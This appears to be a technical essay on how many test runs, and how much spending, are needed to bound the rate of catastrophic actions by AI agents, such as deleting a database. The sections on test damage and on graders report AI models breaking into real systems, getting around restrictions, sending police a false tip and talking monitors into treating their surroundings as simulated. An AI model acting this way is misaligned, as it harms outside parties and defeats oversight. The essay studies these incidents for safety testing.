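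Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this situation for software whose assessors require every known fault to be removed. Their conservative rule counts both the failure and the earlier successes, and assumes that the repair changed nothing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give an example in which the assessor wants 99% probability that the software will handle its next 46 demands (occasions on which it has to act) correctly. An assessor who starts with no preference for any failure rate needs 4,602 demands without a failure, 9,229 in total if one fails, and 13,855 if two fail.

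In this example, restarting always requires fewer demands than the counting rule. The failure must occur by demand 4,602, or the test would already have ended, so a restart requires at most 9,204 demands in total. The counting rule requires 9,229 even if the failure came on the first demand. The weakness of the counting rule is that it ignores whether the repair lowered or raised the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on how much the failure rate could rise. In their view, the only way to gain confidence that this has not happened is to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure.

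A new model version raises the same problem on a larger scale, because retraining can change the model's behaviour in any situation, whereas a repair to ordinary software may alter only a few lines. The three million clean runs of the old version therefore contribute nothing to a rule-of-three bound on the new one. A company that replaces its model every month and can run a million tests a day could retest each version for a failure rate of one in a million in three days. A test for one failure a year would take three years, so the company would always replace the model before the test finished.

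The developer's record offers limited evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n previous uses. If each use has the same unknown chance of success, and every value of that chance was equally plausible at the start, the probability that the next use succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five model versions that all met the target, the sixth would have a one-in-seven chance of missing it. The calculation also assumes that the company knows the first five met the target, which would take five complete tests.

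Old evidence remains useful for parts of the system that did not change. If a separate, unchanged program checks every database command and blocks deletions, earlier tests of it still apply to the commands they covered, but the new model may send commands that the old one never tried. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this kind of separation because a small safety component is easier to assess than a whole system.

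### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Aviation engineers met the same obstacle more than thirty years ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined flight-control software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. Software failing at that rate would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies side by side would reduce the expected wait to 114 years.

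Even that would not be an adequate test. The two NASA researchers considered a test that ends at the first failure and compared software that meets the requirement with software ten times worse. If the test is set so that the good software passes 95% of the time, the bad software passes more than half the time. Reducing the bad software's pass rate to roughly 1% means waiting for up to three failures, which takes an expected 342 years with 10,000 copies.

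They found an exception for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles ten inputs a second in normal use needs 1.1 million years of testing, but one that handles a single input a day needs only 1.3 years. Flight-control software acts too often to benefit. For language-model agents, the exception helps a small firm running 100 episodes a day more than a company running a million.

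Butler and Finelli also considered two ways to avoid the long test. One was to measure how reliability improved as programmers fixed bugs and extrapolate the trend. In one program, the failure probability per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aviation requirement, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini observed the same diminishing returns in a military command system. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the software less.

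The other was redundancy. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and some versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for every version.

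The same applies to an agent with a second model that checks its commands. Suppose the agent attempts a deletion once in 1,000 episodes and the checker misses one dangerous command in 1,000. The combined rate is one in a million only if the checker misses the agent's deletions no more or less often than other dangerous commands. It may miss them more often, because a production database with a name like "test-copy" could mislead both models. Without other evidence about how often the checker misses these deletions, testers have to count failures of the combined system, which takes as many runs as before.

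The argument reached a wider public through self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), examined how far these cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The report assumed a fleet of 100 self-driving cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

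| Claim about the death rate, at 95% confidence | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| No higher than for human drivers, after no deaths | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Lower than for human drivers, if truly 20% lower (passes 50% of the time) | 5 billion | 225 years |
| The same claim (passes 80% of the time) | 11 billion | 518 years |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from applying the rule of three to miles instead of episodes, and it has the same weakness. Cars that are 20% safer than human drivers would get through 275 million miles without a death only 9% of the time. So Kalra and Paddock also calculate the distance for a test that such cars would usually pass, which is forty times as long, or about 11 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% safer, the test would take 215 billion miles. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million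 miles by the end of 2015.

Test-driving was practical for more common events. The imagined fleet could drive 3.9 million miles in two months, and doing so without an injury would show that its rate of reported injuries is no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone. They called for other methods, such as simulation and limited pilot schemes, and for rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in.

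Agents are easier to test at scale than cars and aircraft because a test episode can run on a copy of the database, in parallel with thousands of others. Three million runs are therefore conceivable, whereas driving 275 million miles before release was not. The yearly targets in the first table are still out of reach, for the same reason as in 1993.

### Starting from prior evidence

The calculations so far assume that nothing is known about the agent before the test. A company usually knows something already, and Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. The tester expresses it as a prior distribution and updates the prior with the test results. The resulting posterior distribution gives the probability that the rate is below the target.

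A prior that treats all failure rates as equally plausible saves almost nothing. Littlewood and Strigini show that, with such a prior, a system that has worked without failure for some period has a 50% chance of working for another period of the same length. More generally, after n clean episodes the chance that the next N will also be clean is about:

n/(n + N)

After three million clean runs, the agent with a million episodes a day has a 75% chance of getting through its first day without a deletion. A 95% chance of getting through the first year requires 6.9 billion clean runs, which is 19 times the yearly volume. This is a third of the 21 billion in the earlier calculation because the claim is weaker. The formula averages the risk over all plausible failure rates, while the earlier calculation kept the risk to at most 5% even at the upper bound on the failure rate.

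A more informative prior can reduce the number of runs needed. Testers often use a Beta(a, b) distribution, which is easy to update. After n runs with k failures, it becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k). When a is 1, the prior has the same effect as about b earlier clean runs, and the probability that the rate is below p is 1 − (1 − p)^b.

Suppose the company chooses Beta(1; 2,000,000) based on simulations and experience with similar agents. Before the test, the probability that the failure rate is below one in a million is 1 − e^(−2), or 86.5%. To raise that probability to 95%, the company needs about 996,000 clean runs, because the two million imaginary runs and the real ones must total about three million. One deletion during the test would raise the required total to 4.74 million runs, 2.74 million of them real.

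The reduction in testing is only as credible as the evidence behind the two million imaginary runs. Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that should have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, although the testers can run it for only 1,000. They found a prior that gives this even chance after 1,000 hours without failure, but it already gave the system a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours before the test. The test raised that chance only to 50%, which would give anyone who doubted the system at the start little reason to change their mind.

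The shape of the distribution can also matter more than the tester realises. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that people often choose a distribution for mathematical convenience. A full curve assigns a probability to every range of failure rates, including ranges the tester knows nothing about. A test with few or no failures gives too little evidence to correct these unintended assumptions.

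Their alternative is conservative Bayesian inference. The tester states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation then uses whichever prior gives the least favourable answer among all those consistent with these beliefs. In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to self-driving cars, the tester gives a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below some very good level ε, which the engineers were aiming for. After n clean runs, the lowest possible probability that the rate is below the target p is approximately:

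θ · e^(−nε) / (θ · e^(−nε) + (1 − θ) · e^(−np))

This worst case places all the favourable belief exactly at ε and the rest just above p, where a bad agent is hardest to detect. For cars, 90% prior confidence that the death rate is a hundred times lower than that of human drivers reduces the 275 million miles to 69 million. The next table applies the formula to an agent with a target of one in a million and an ε of one in 100 million.

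| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100 million | Clean runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.97 million |
| 80% | 1.57 million |
| 90% | 0.75 million |
| 95% | 0 |

With 50% prior confidence in the engineering goal, the company saves less than 1% of the three million runs in the ordinary test. With 95%, it needs no test, because it is already 95% confident in a goal stricter than the target. Between these values, the final confidence comes partly from the prior and partly from the test, and a reader can see how much each contributes. The engineering goal has to be stricter than the target. If the company were 90% sure only that the rate was below one in a million, its prior might put 90% of the probability just below that limit and 10% just above it. Clean runs would then never raise the worst-case probability of meeting the target above 90%.

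Under this method, a failure during the test greatly increases the number of runs needed. If no agent could have a rate below one in a trillion, perhaps because of hardware faults, a company that started with 90% confidence and sees one deletion needs 14.6 million runs instead of 0.75 million. The ordinary test with one allowed failure needs 4.74 million. The increase is so large because, after a failure, the worst-case prior places the favourable belief at one in a trillion. A deletion would be almost impossible at that rate, so seeing one is strong evidence against it.

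Salako and Muhammad measured how much a convenient prior can reduce the number of demands required without the tester noticing. They started from the uniform distribution behind the figure of 4,602 demands and kept only the probabilities it gave to failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The least favourable prior with the same three probabilities required 46,861 demands without a failure to support the same claim. The uniform distribution's shape within those ranges, which no evidence supported, had therefore cut the number of demands by about nine-tenths. They also found that if the tester specifies the prior too loosely, no number of further successes can establish the claim after a single failure.

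Supporters of priors accept that the starting belief can decide the result, but argue that it can be justified and checked like any other part of a safety argument. Zhao and colleagues consider the best source for this belief to be a simple safety component that engineers can verify by conventional means. They suggest starting with the share of similar components, verified to the same standard, that turned out to have no dangerous faults after long use, then lowering that figure to allow for doubts about the data. Ignoring such evidence also has a drawback, because it means treating an agent that has no permission to delete a database the same as one with full administrator rights.

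This reply is convincing for permission checks and other ordinary software around the model. It is much weaker for the model itself, because we have no long record of similar models with measured failure rates near one in a million. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that for extremely strict requirements, the result still depends strongly on prior beliefs. Even a good prior can leave a very large number of tests to run. For the company that accepts a 5% chance of a deletion in a year, 90% prior confidence that the agent is already a hundred times safer than required reduces the test from 21 billion clean runs to 5.4 billion.

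## The cost of running and grading episodes

The required number of runs becomes a budget once the company knows what each run costs. For a campaign of n runs:

cost = n × (m + t + g) + f × h

For each run, m is the price of the model's tokens, t the price of the tools and environment, and g the price of grading. The grader flags f runs as possible failures, and a person reviews each at a cost of h. Building the test environment is a separate, one-off expense.

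### Why agent runs cost more than answers

A chatbot needs only one model call to answer a question, while an agent calls the model again after every action. Each call includes the whole record so far, including the instruction, the earlier actions and everything the tools returned. A single task can take dozens of steps, as Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *EarlyEval*, and long tasks can take hundreds.

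Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record. At step k the model reads 1,000 × k tokens, so over T steps it reads:

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + T) = 500 × T × (T + 1)

If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record and the model processes the whole record at every step, a 100-step run ends with a record of 100,000 tokens but uses 5.05 million input tokens in total. A 200-step run uses 20.1 million, about four times as many. Google charges $3 per million input tokens for Gemini 4 Neon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that price, the input for the 100-step run costs $15.15, while a single 1,000-token question costs 0.3 cents.

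Providers reduce this cost by caching, or storing text the model has already processed and charging less to read it again. With a 90% discount on repeated text, the input for the 100-step run would cost $1.79. Cheaper caching does not always make runs cheaper. Anthropic cut its price for cached text by 75% with Claude Fable 5.1, but the average task cost 20% more than on Fable 5, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026).

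### Measured costs and durations

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest public record of costs. It covers 21,730 episodes, run with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each. The table adds figures from June and November 2026. The June figures are the whole-benchmark costs listed by Shi and colleagues, divided by the number of tasks in each benchmark. The November figures are Artificial Analysis' averages for coding agents.

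| Agent and tasks | Date | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models on nine benchmarks | 2025 | $1.84 |
| GPT-5.5 on GAIA (web research) | June 2026 | $0.74 |
| Claude 5 on SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | June 2026 | $1.43 |
| Claude 5 on Commit0 (writing software libraries) | June 2026 | $12.48 |
| Gemini 4 Neon on coding tasks | November 2026 | $6.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 on coding tasks | November 2026 | $12.61 |
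| Claude Fable 5.2 on coding tasks | November 2026 | $15.47 |

The cost of running episodes depends on the harness as well as the model. On one web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues paid $171 to run GPT-5 in one harness and $1,577 to run Claude Sonnet 4 in another, although the two agents' accuracy differed by only two percentage points. A company has to test the agent it will deploy, so it can't save money by testing a cheaper one.

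Runs also take time. Gemini 4 Neon needs about 21 minutes per task on Artificial Analysis' general index, and its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, needs about 36. A company would have to keep about 14,600 runs going at once to complete a million 21-minute runs a day. By comparison, Kapoor and colleagues used hundreds of virtual machines. Some runs take far longer. Anthropic reports that the runs in which Claude models broke into real systems each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Completing a million 10-hour runs a day would require keeping about 417,000 going at once.

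### Budgets by target rate

The next table shows the total cost of the clean runs needed at 95% confidence, for four prices per run. The last row is the target for a company that runs a million episodes a day and accepts a 5% chance of at least one failure in a year.

| Target rate | At $1 a run | At $1.84 | At $6.86 | At $15.47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $3,000 | $5,500 | $20,500 | $46,300 |
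| 1 in 10,000 | $30,000 | $55,100 | $205,000 | $463,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $300,000 | $551,000 | $2.1 million | $4.6 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $3.0 million | $5.5 million | $20.6 million | $46.3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | $3.0 billion | $5.5 billion | $20.6 billion | $46.3 billion |
| 1 in 7.1 billion | $21.3 billion | $39.2 billion | $146 billion | $330 billion |

These figures cover only the model's tokens, which are usually the largest cost. For three million runs at $6.86 each, a virtual machine at an assumed 10 cents an hour adds about $105,000. A second model that reads each 100,000-token record once, at $3 per million tokens, adds $900,000. Together they raise the total cost by about 5%.

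Turning the calculation round gives the lowest failure rate that a budget B can establish when each run costs c:

p ≈ 3c/B

At $6.86 an episode, a million dollars pays for enough episodes to bound the rate of catastrophic actions at about one in 49,000. Ordinary evaluations cost much less. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median API bill for one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800. At $1.84 an episode, that would pay for 435 episodes, enough for a bound of about one in 145.

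Whether $20.6 million is expensive depends on the size of the deployment. A company that runs a million episodes a day at $6.86 each spends that much every three days. The small firm with 100 episodes a day spends about $250,000 a year on its agent, but showing that the yearly risk of a deletion is below 5% would cost it $14.6 million, or 58 times as much.

Estimating the failure rate precisely takes more runs than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues calculate that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about 10 million model calls. Bounding the rate at one in 100,000 takes only 300,000 runs with no failures. The mathematics problems they studied take one call each, but an agent would need to run 10 million complete episodes, which would cost $68.6 million at the same price per run.

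Ending runs early saves some money, but it is risky when the failure is rare. Shi and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from an unfinished run whether the agent would solve its task. On SWE-bench Verified, the classifiers ended about 35% of runs early and saved 33% of input tokens, with 95% accuracy. That accuracy is good enough for ranking agents by average score but no use for a claim about one run in a million, because the agent might have deleted the database in the steps the tester skipped. A tester can safely end a run once the failure has happened or the agent has permanently lost access to the database.

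### Failures the grader misses

A count of zero failures is only as good as the grader. If the grader catches a share s of failures, it detects them at a rate of s × p. A test of n runs with no detected failure therefore puts a bound of 3/n on s × p, and dividing by s gives the bound on the failure rate itself:

p ≈ 3/(ns)

The number of runs needed for a given target rises by the same factor. A target of one in a million requires 3.0 million runs with a perfect grader, 3.3 million if the grader catches 90% of failures, 6.0 million if it catches 50%, and 30 million if it catches 10%.

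Testers can lower the cost of grading by running a cheap filter before an expensive grader. In its search of 481 million transcripts, Anthropic first scanned for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and then had Claude review only the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. At 30 cents a transcript, reviewing the full set would have cost $144 million and reviewing the flagged ones $2.8 million. But failures that the filter misses never reach the grader. If the filter passes on 95% of failures and the grader catches 90% of those, s is 85.5%.

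Crashed runs weaken a clean result in a similar way. In three of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues examined, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. If the test environment breaks before the agent can reach the database, the grader correctly marks the run clean because nothing was deleted, but the run reveals little about what the agent would have done. A tester should decide in advance which crashes make a run invalid and leave those runs out of n.

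### Measuring a grader without real failures

Reading a random sample of the runs that the grader passed is almost useless for checking how often it misses rare failures. Suppose the agent fails once in a million runs and the grader misses half the failures. After three million runs, the grader will have missed one or two on average, and a sample of 1,000 passed runs has about a 0.05% chance of containing one. Reading the flagged runs doesn't measure s either. Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of flagged logs by hand, which showed how many of the flags were correct but not how many cases the tool had missed.

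Testers can instead stage failures. A script, or an agent with instructions to do so, deletes the database in a sealed copy of the system, and the tester mixes the resulting records with ordinary ones before the grader sees them. If the grader catches all M staged failures, the 95% lower bound on s is:

s ≥ 0.05^(1/M) ≈ 1 − 3/M

This is the rule of three applied to the grader's misses. Catching 59 out of 59 staged failures shows that s is at least 95%, and catching 299 out of 299 shows that it is at least 99%. Even at $15 a run, 299 runs cost less than $5,000.

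If the bound on s and the bound on the agent's failure rate each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the combined result could be wrong up to 10% of the time. Keeping the total at 5% and splitting it equally between the two bounds, with 300 staged failures, raises the number of runs needed for one in a million from 3.0 million to 3.73 million. Staging more failures and giving the grader a smaller share of the 5% costs less. With 1,000 staged failures, a 0.5% chance of error for the grader and 4.5% for the agent, the test needs 3.12 million runs.

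The calculation assumes the grader catches real failures as reliably as staged ones. A staged deletion may be easy to spot, but an agent's mistaken deletion of a real database may be harder to catch if the agent first wrote several pages explaining why it must be a test copy. Anthropic found this problem when it tested its monitors on break-ins it already knew about. Monitors that read the models' reasoning caught every incident except the one involving Claude Mythos 5, which they missed because they too accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated.

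Known incidents are more realistic than staged ones, but there are too few to measure s well. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding product would have stopped two of the three main incidents. Even if those three were a random sample of such incidents, the 95% lower bound on the share caught would be 13.5%. Catching all three would have raised the bound to 37%.

A third source of evidence is milder failures that happen more often, such as deleting a temporary table. Two graders examine the same runs separately. If the second grader flags 60 real cases and the first flags 54 of those, this suggests that s is about 90% for the first. This estimate is too high if some cases are hard for both graders, and it is weak evidence of how well the first grader catches deletions of a production database if those look different.

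For the coding agent, using a program that checks the database itself as the grader avoids much of this difficulty, because its result doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. Staged deletions are still worth running, because the program may check the wrong copy or run before a delayed deletion takes effect.

### False alarms

If a grader wrongly flags one clean run in 10,000, three million runs produce about 300 false alarms. An agent that fails at the target rate of one in a million would add about three real failures, so roughly 99% of the flags would be false. Someone has to review the flags, because counting them all as failures would give an upper bound of about 110 in a million, however safe the agent was.

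Reviewing flags is cheap compared with running the episodes. In a cost comparison that The Decoder describes, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, assumed that expert work costs $150 an hour. At that rate, reviewing 300 flags for half an hour each costs $22,500.

A grader that raises many more false alarms can therefore be worth using if it also catches more failures. Suppose a grader catches 50% of failures and wrongly flags one clean run in 10,000, and the tester can adjust it to catch 95% but wrongly flag one in 100. Review costs rise to about $2.4 million, but the test needs 3.2 million runs instead of 6.0 million. At $6.86 a run plus machine and grading costs, that saves about $20 million. The main risk is that reviewers, who must read about 31,500 false alarms, will dismiss a real deletion among them. If they wrongly dismiss one real failure in ten, the value of s for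 the whole process falls from 95% to 85.5%.

### Damage done by the tests

A test on live systems can cause the failures it is meant to rule out. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the target has a 95% chance of failing at least once in a full-length test, whatever the target is. On a production system, a failed test would mean real damage, such as the loss of a database.

Agents can also do harm that the tester never thought to define as a failure. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world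 impact.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false eyewitness account of an unsolved killing. Neither the police nor Anthropic knew until the company found the message in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). A company running a million tests a day would have completed 72 million in that time. Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) reports that Claude agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal tests. Stan adds that US officials told AI companies to notify affected parties and fix such incidents, so harmful test runs now create more work after the test.

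Such actions can be common when testers loosen the usual restrictions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately enabled and Anthropic's cyber safeguards switched off. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model had been asked to carry out an attack, and routine coding work should produce far fewer such actions. But at one harmful action per 100,000 runs, a campaign of three million runs would still cause about 30.

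### What isolation adds to the bill

The remedy is to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with copies of the database and other services and no outside connection. Telling the agent it has no internet access is not enough, as the break-ins during Anthropic's tests showed. Choosing fictional targets is not enough either. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company normally checks that its invented names do not belong to real businesses, but in one exercise it missed a little-known domain, and the agent targeted the real site in a handful of runs.

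Much of the cost is engineering. The tester has to build stand-ins for every service the agent uses, reset them before each run and confirm that nothing can get out. Kapoor and colleagues had to write their system for managing virtual machines from scratch. Before they had a common harness, setting up a benchmark could take a person a week, and afterwards it took hours. This expense is mostly fixed, so it adds more per run to small tests. An environment that costs $2 million to build adds 67 cents a run to a test of three million runs, but $668 a run to a test of 2,995.

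Live monitoring adds to the cost. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI is adding similar monitoring and new network controls to its cyber tests.

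Ending a run in this way leaves its result unknown. The tester can't discard it, because an agent that is trying to escape its environment may be more likely than usual to delete a database next. Counting the run as a failure is cautious but expensive. At $6.86 a run, a test plan to bound the failure rate at one in a million costs about $12 million more if it allows for one failure from the start than if it allows for none. Testers can avoid part of this expense by using a sandbox with no outside connection, where they can let a suspicious run continue to its end.

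## Whether test runs are independent and resemble deployment

Suppose the company writes 1,000 prompts for its coding agent and runs the agent 1,000 times on each. If the agent never deletes the database, the rule of three, applied to all one million runs, gives an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶ on the failure rate. Suppose also that one in every 2,000 prompts from real users always leads to a deletion. The true failure rate is then 5 × 10⁻⁴, about 170 times the bound. Since (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.61, a random set of 1,000 prompts has a 61% chance of containing none of the dangerous ones. The procedure would therefore give a wrong bound in about 61% of tests, when it should do so in at most 5%.

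The million runs contain only 1,000 draws from the situations that users create. How much this matters depends on how the failures are spread across those situations. Every agent in the table has a failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴.

| Where the agent fails | Chance that the test contains no failure |
|---|---|
| On every prompt, in 1 run in 2,000 | practically zero |
| On 1 prompt in 20, in 1% of runs | practically zero |
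| On 1 prompt in 200, in 10% of runs | 0.7% |
| On 1 prompt in 2,000, in every run | 61% |

With one run on each of a million different prompts, all four agents would almost certainly fail at least once.

A tester can calculate a safe bound without knowing how the elicitation probability e(x) varies across prompts. For a randomly drawn prompt, the chance of m clean runs is the average of (1 − e(x))^m. This is at most the average of 1 − e(x), which is 1 − p. A test of T random prompts is therefore clean with probability at most (1 − p)^T, and the bound on p is about 3/T. For 1,000 prompts the bound is 0.3%, no matter how often the tester repeats each one. Showing that p is below one in a million, with no assumption about how e(x) varies, takes three million different prompts.

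Each repeated run counts as a full test if the agent will meet only the tested situations in deployment. For example, if it runs only the same 1,000 scheduled jobs, each equally often, a million test runs without a failure, spread evenly over those jobs, bound its failure rate at 3 × 10⁻⁶.

### The design effect

Statisticians describe the similarity of results within a group by the intraclass correlation, ρ. For repeated runs of the same prompts, it is the share of the variance that comes from differences between situations:

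ρ = Var[e(x)] / (p(1 − p))

It is 0 if every situation is equally risky and 1 if each situation either always or never leads to failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the standard correction to safety tests. With m runs per prompt, the variance of the measured rate is larger than for independent runs by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

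Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In the opening example, ρ is 1 and m is 1,000, so the million runs are equivalent to 1,000 independent ones. The formula also covers groups of different prompts written from one template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and the effective sample size is 29% of the number of runs.

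As m grows, the value of repeating one prompt approaches that of 1/ρ independent runs. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 when language models repeatedly classified the same item on one benchmark, so ten ratings of an item were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

Agents also tend to get the same result when they repeat a task. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents up to 64 times per question on GAIA, a web-research benchmark, and found correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 between runs of the same question. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 99 programming problems to 16 models, five times each under two prompt wordings. They found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95, and about 80% of problems had the same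 outcome in all five runs. At correlations between 0.30 and 0.95, a thousand runs of one prompt provide only as much information as 1.1 to 3.3 independent runs.

These correlations describe success at ordinary tasks, and the correlation for a catastrophic action may be very different. If only a rare kind of situation is dangerous, ρ is roughly the elicitation probability in that situation, which was 1 in 1,000 for agent B in the first section and 1 for agent C. We can't estimate ρ from a clean test, because every result is the same. For the same reason, the clustered standard errors that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends for related questions are zero after a clean test.

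Kaur also warns that putting the effective sample size into the binomial formula is only a rough method. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which assumes that elicitation probabilities follow a beta distribution across prompts. The choice matters when there are many repeats. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand runs of one prompt count as about 10 independent runs by the design effect and 43 under the beta-binomial model. The second figure is higher because the beta distribution includes many prompts with small risks, which long repetition would expose. If the dangerous prompts instead all fail in 10% of runs and the others never fail, the correct figure is 10, and the beta-binomial bound is about four times too low. A test with no failures would not show which model to use.

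### What repeats are good for

Repeating a prompt can show whether it is dangerous. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested two small open models on 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark, first five times per prompt and then, in a separate run, 150 times per prompt.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
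| Unsafe answers, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 runs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed in the longer test | 790 | 214 |

Running thirty times as many tests hardly changed the overall failure rates, but it revealed about a thousand dangerous prompts that had looked safe. Gemma never failed on about 95% of its prompts in 150 runs each, and it failed on the rest about 12% of the time on average.

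Broadwater found in earlier work that estimates for a single prompt stabilize after 20 to 50 runs. That many runs is enough for the failure rates in that study, but 50 runs without a failure only give an upper bound of about 6% on one prompt's elicitation probability.

Reports need to state both the number of prompts and the number of runs on each. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total. Readers can calculate a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of dangerous prompts, but not the share of harmful responses, because the card doesn't say how many responses to those four prompts were harmful.

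### Splitting a budget between prompts and repeats

For T random prompts with m runs on each, the variance of the measured failure rate is:

Var[e(x)]/T + E[e(x)(1 − e(x))]/(T × m)

If the total number of runs, T × m, is fixed, only the first term depends on how the tester divides them, and it shrinks as T grows. The best plan is therefore to use as many prompts as possible and run each one once. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs and five times as much variance between tasks as within them. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

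Prompts aren't free, however. A realistic task for the coding agent needs a codebase, a database and a set of credentials. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of repeats that minimises the variance for a given budget. In terms of ρ, their formula is:

m = √((1 − ρ)/ρ × cost of a new prompt/cost of a run)

If a new task costs $100 to build and each run costs $6.86, the formula recommends about four runs per task when ρ is 0.5, 11 when it is 0.1 and 121 when it is 0.001. A wrong guess about ρ can greatly weaken the bound. With a budget of $1 million, a tester who assumes ρ is 0.001 can build 1,075 tasks and run each 121 times. If no run produces a catastrophic action and the assumption is right, the bound is about 0.0026%, but a tester who can't defend the assumption can safely claim only 0.28%. Spending the same budget on 9,358 tasks run once each would have given a bound of 0.032% without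 any assumption about ρ.

Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot of two or three runs per problem to measure the correlation between runs on the same problem, then spending the rest of the budget on new problems. A pilot with no catastrophic failures can't measure how those failures correlate. Milder failures, such as deleting a temporary table, are only a rough guide to that correlation.

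### Faults that affect the whole test

Runs on different prompts can still fail or succeed together. If the test environment accidentally denies the agent permission to delete tables, none of the three million runs will delete one, whatever the agent tries.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, analyse this problem with a model in which each result depends on the one before. Let λ be the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of n clean tests is:

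(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))^(n − 1)

When λ equals p, the results are independent and the formula becomes (1 − p)^n. When λ is 0.99, failures come in bursts that average 100, and n clean tests give a bound of about 300/n instead of 3/n. When λ is 1, the formula gives 1 − p for every n, because the tests either all fail or all succeed. A system that fails once in 10,000 demands would then have a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests. One in 10,000 was the target for a safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. If the tests were independent, about 46,000 clean ones would have shown with 99% confidence that the system met this target.

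An assessor may be fairly sure, but not certain, that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao assumed a 5% prior probability that results are positively correlated and calculated the lowest confidence in the target consistent with such beliefs. As tests without failures accumulated, this confidence rose to a maximum and then fell towards zero. Even a system that meets the target is unlikely to complete a very long series of tests without failing, so eventually the better explanation is that the tests are too easy or that failures go undetected.

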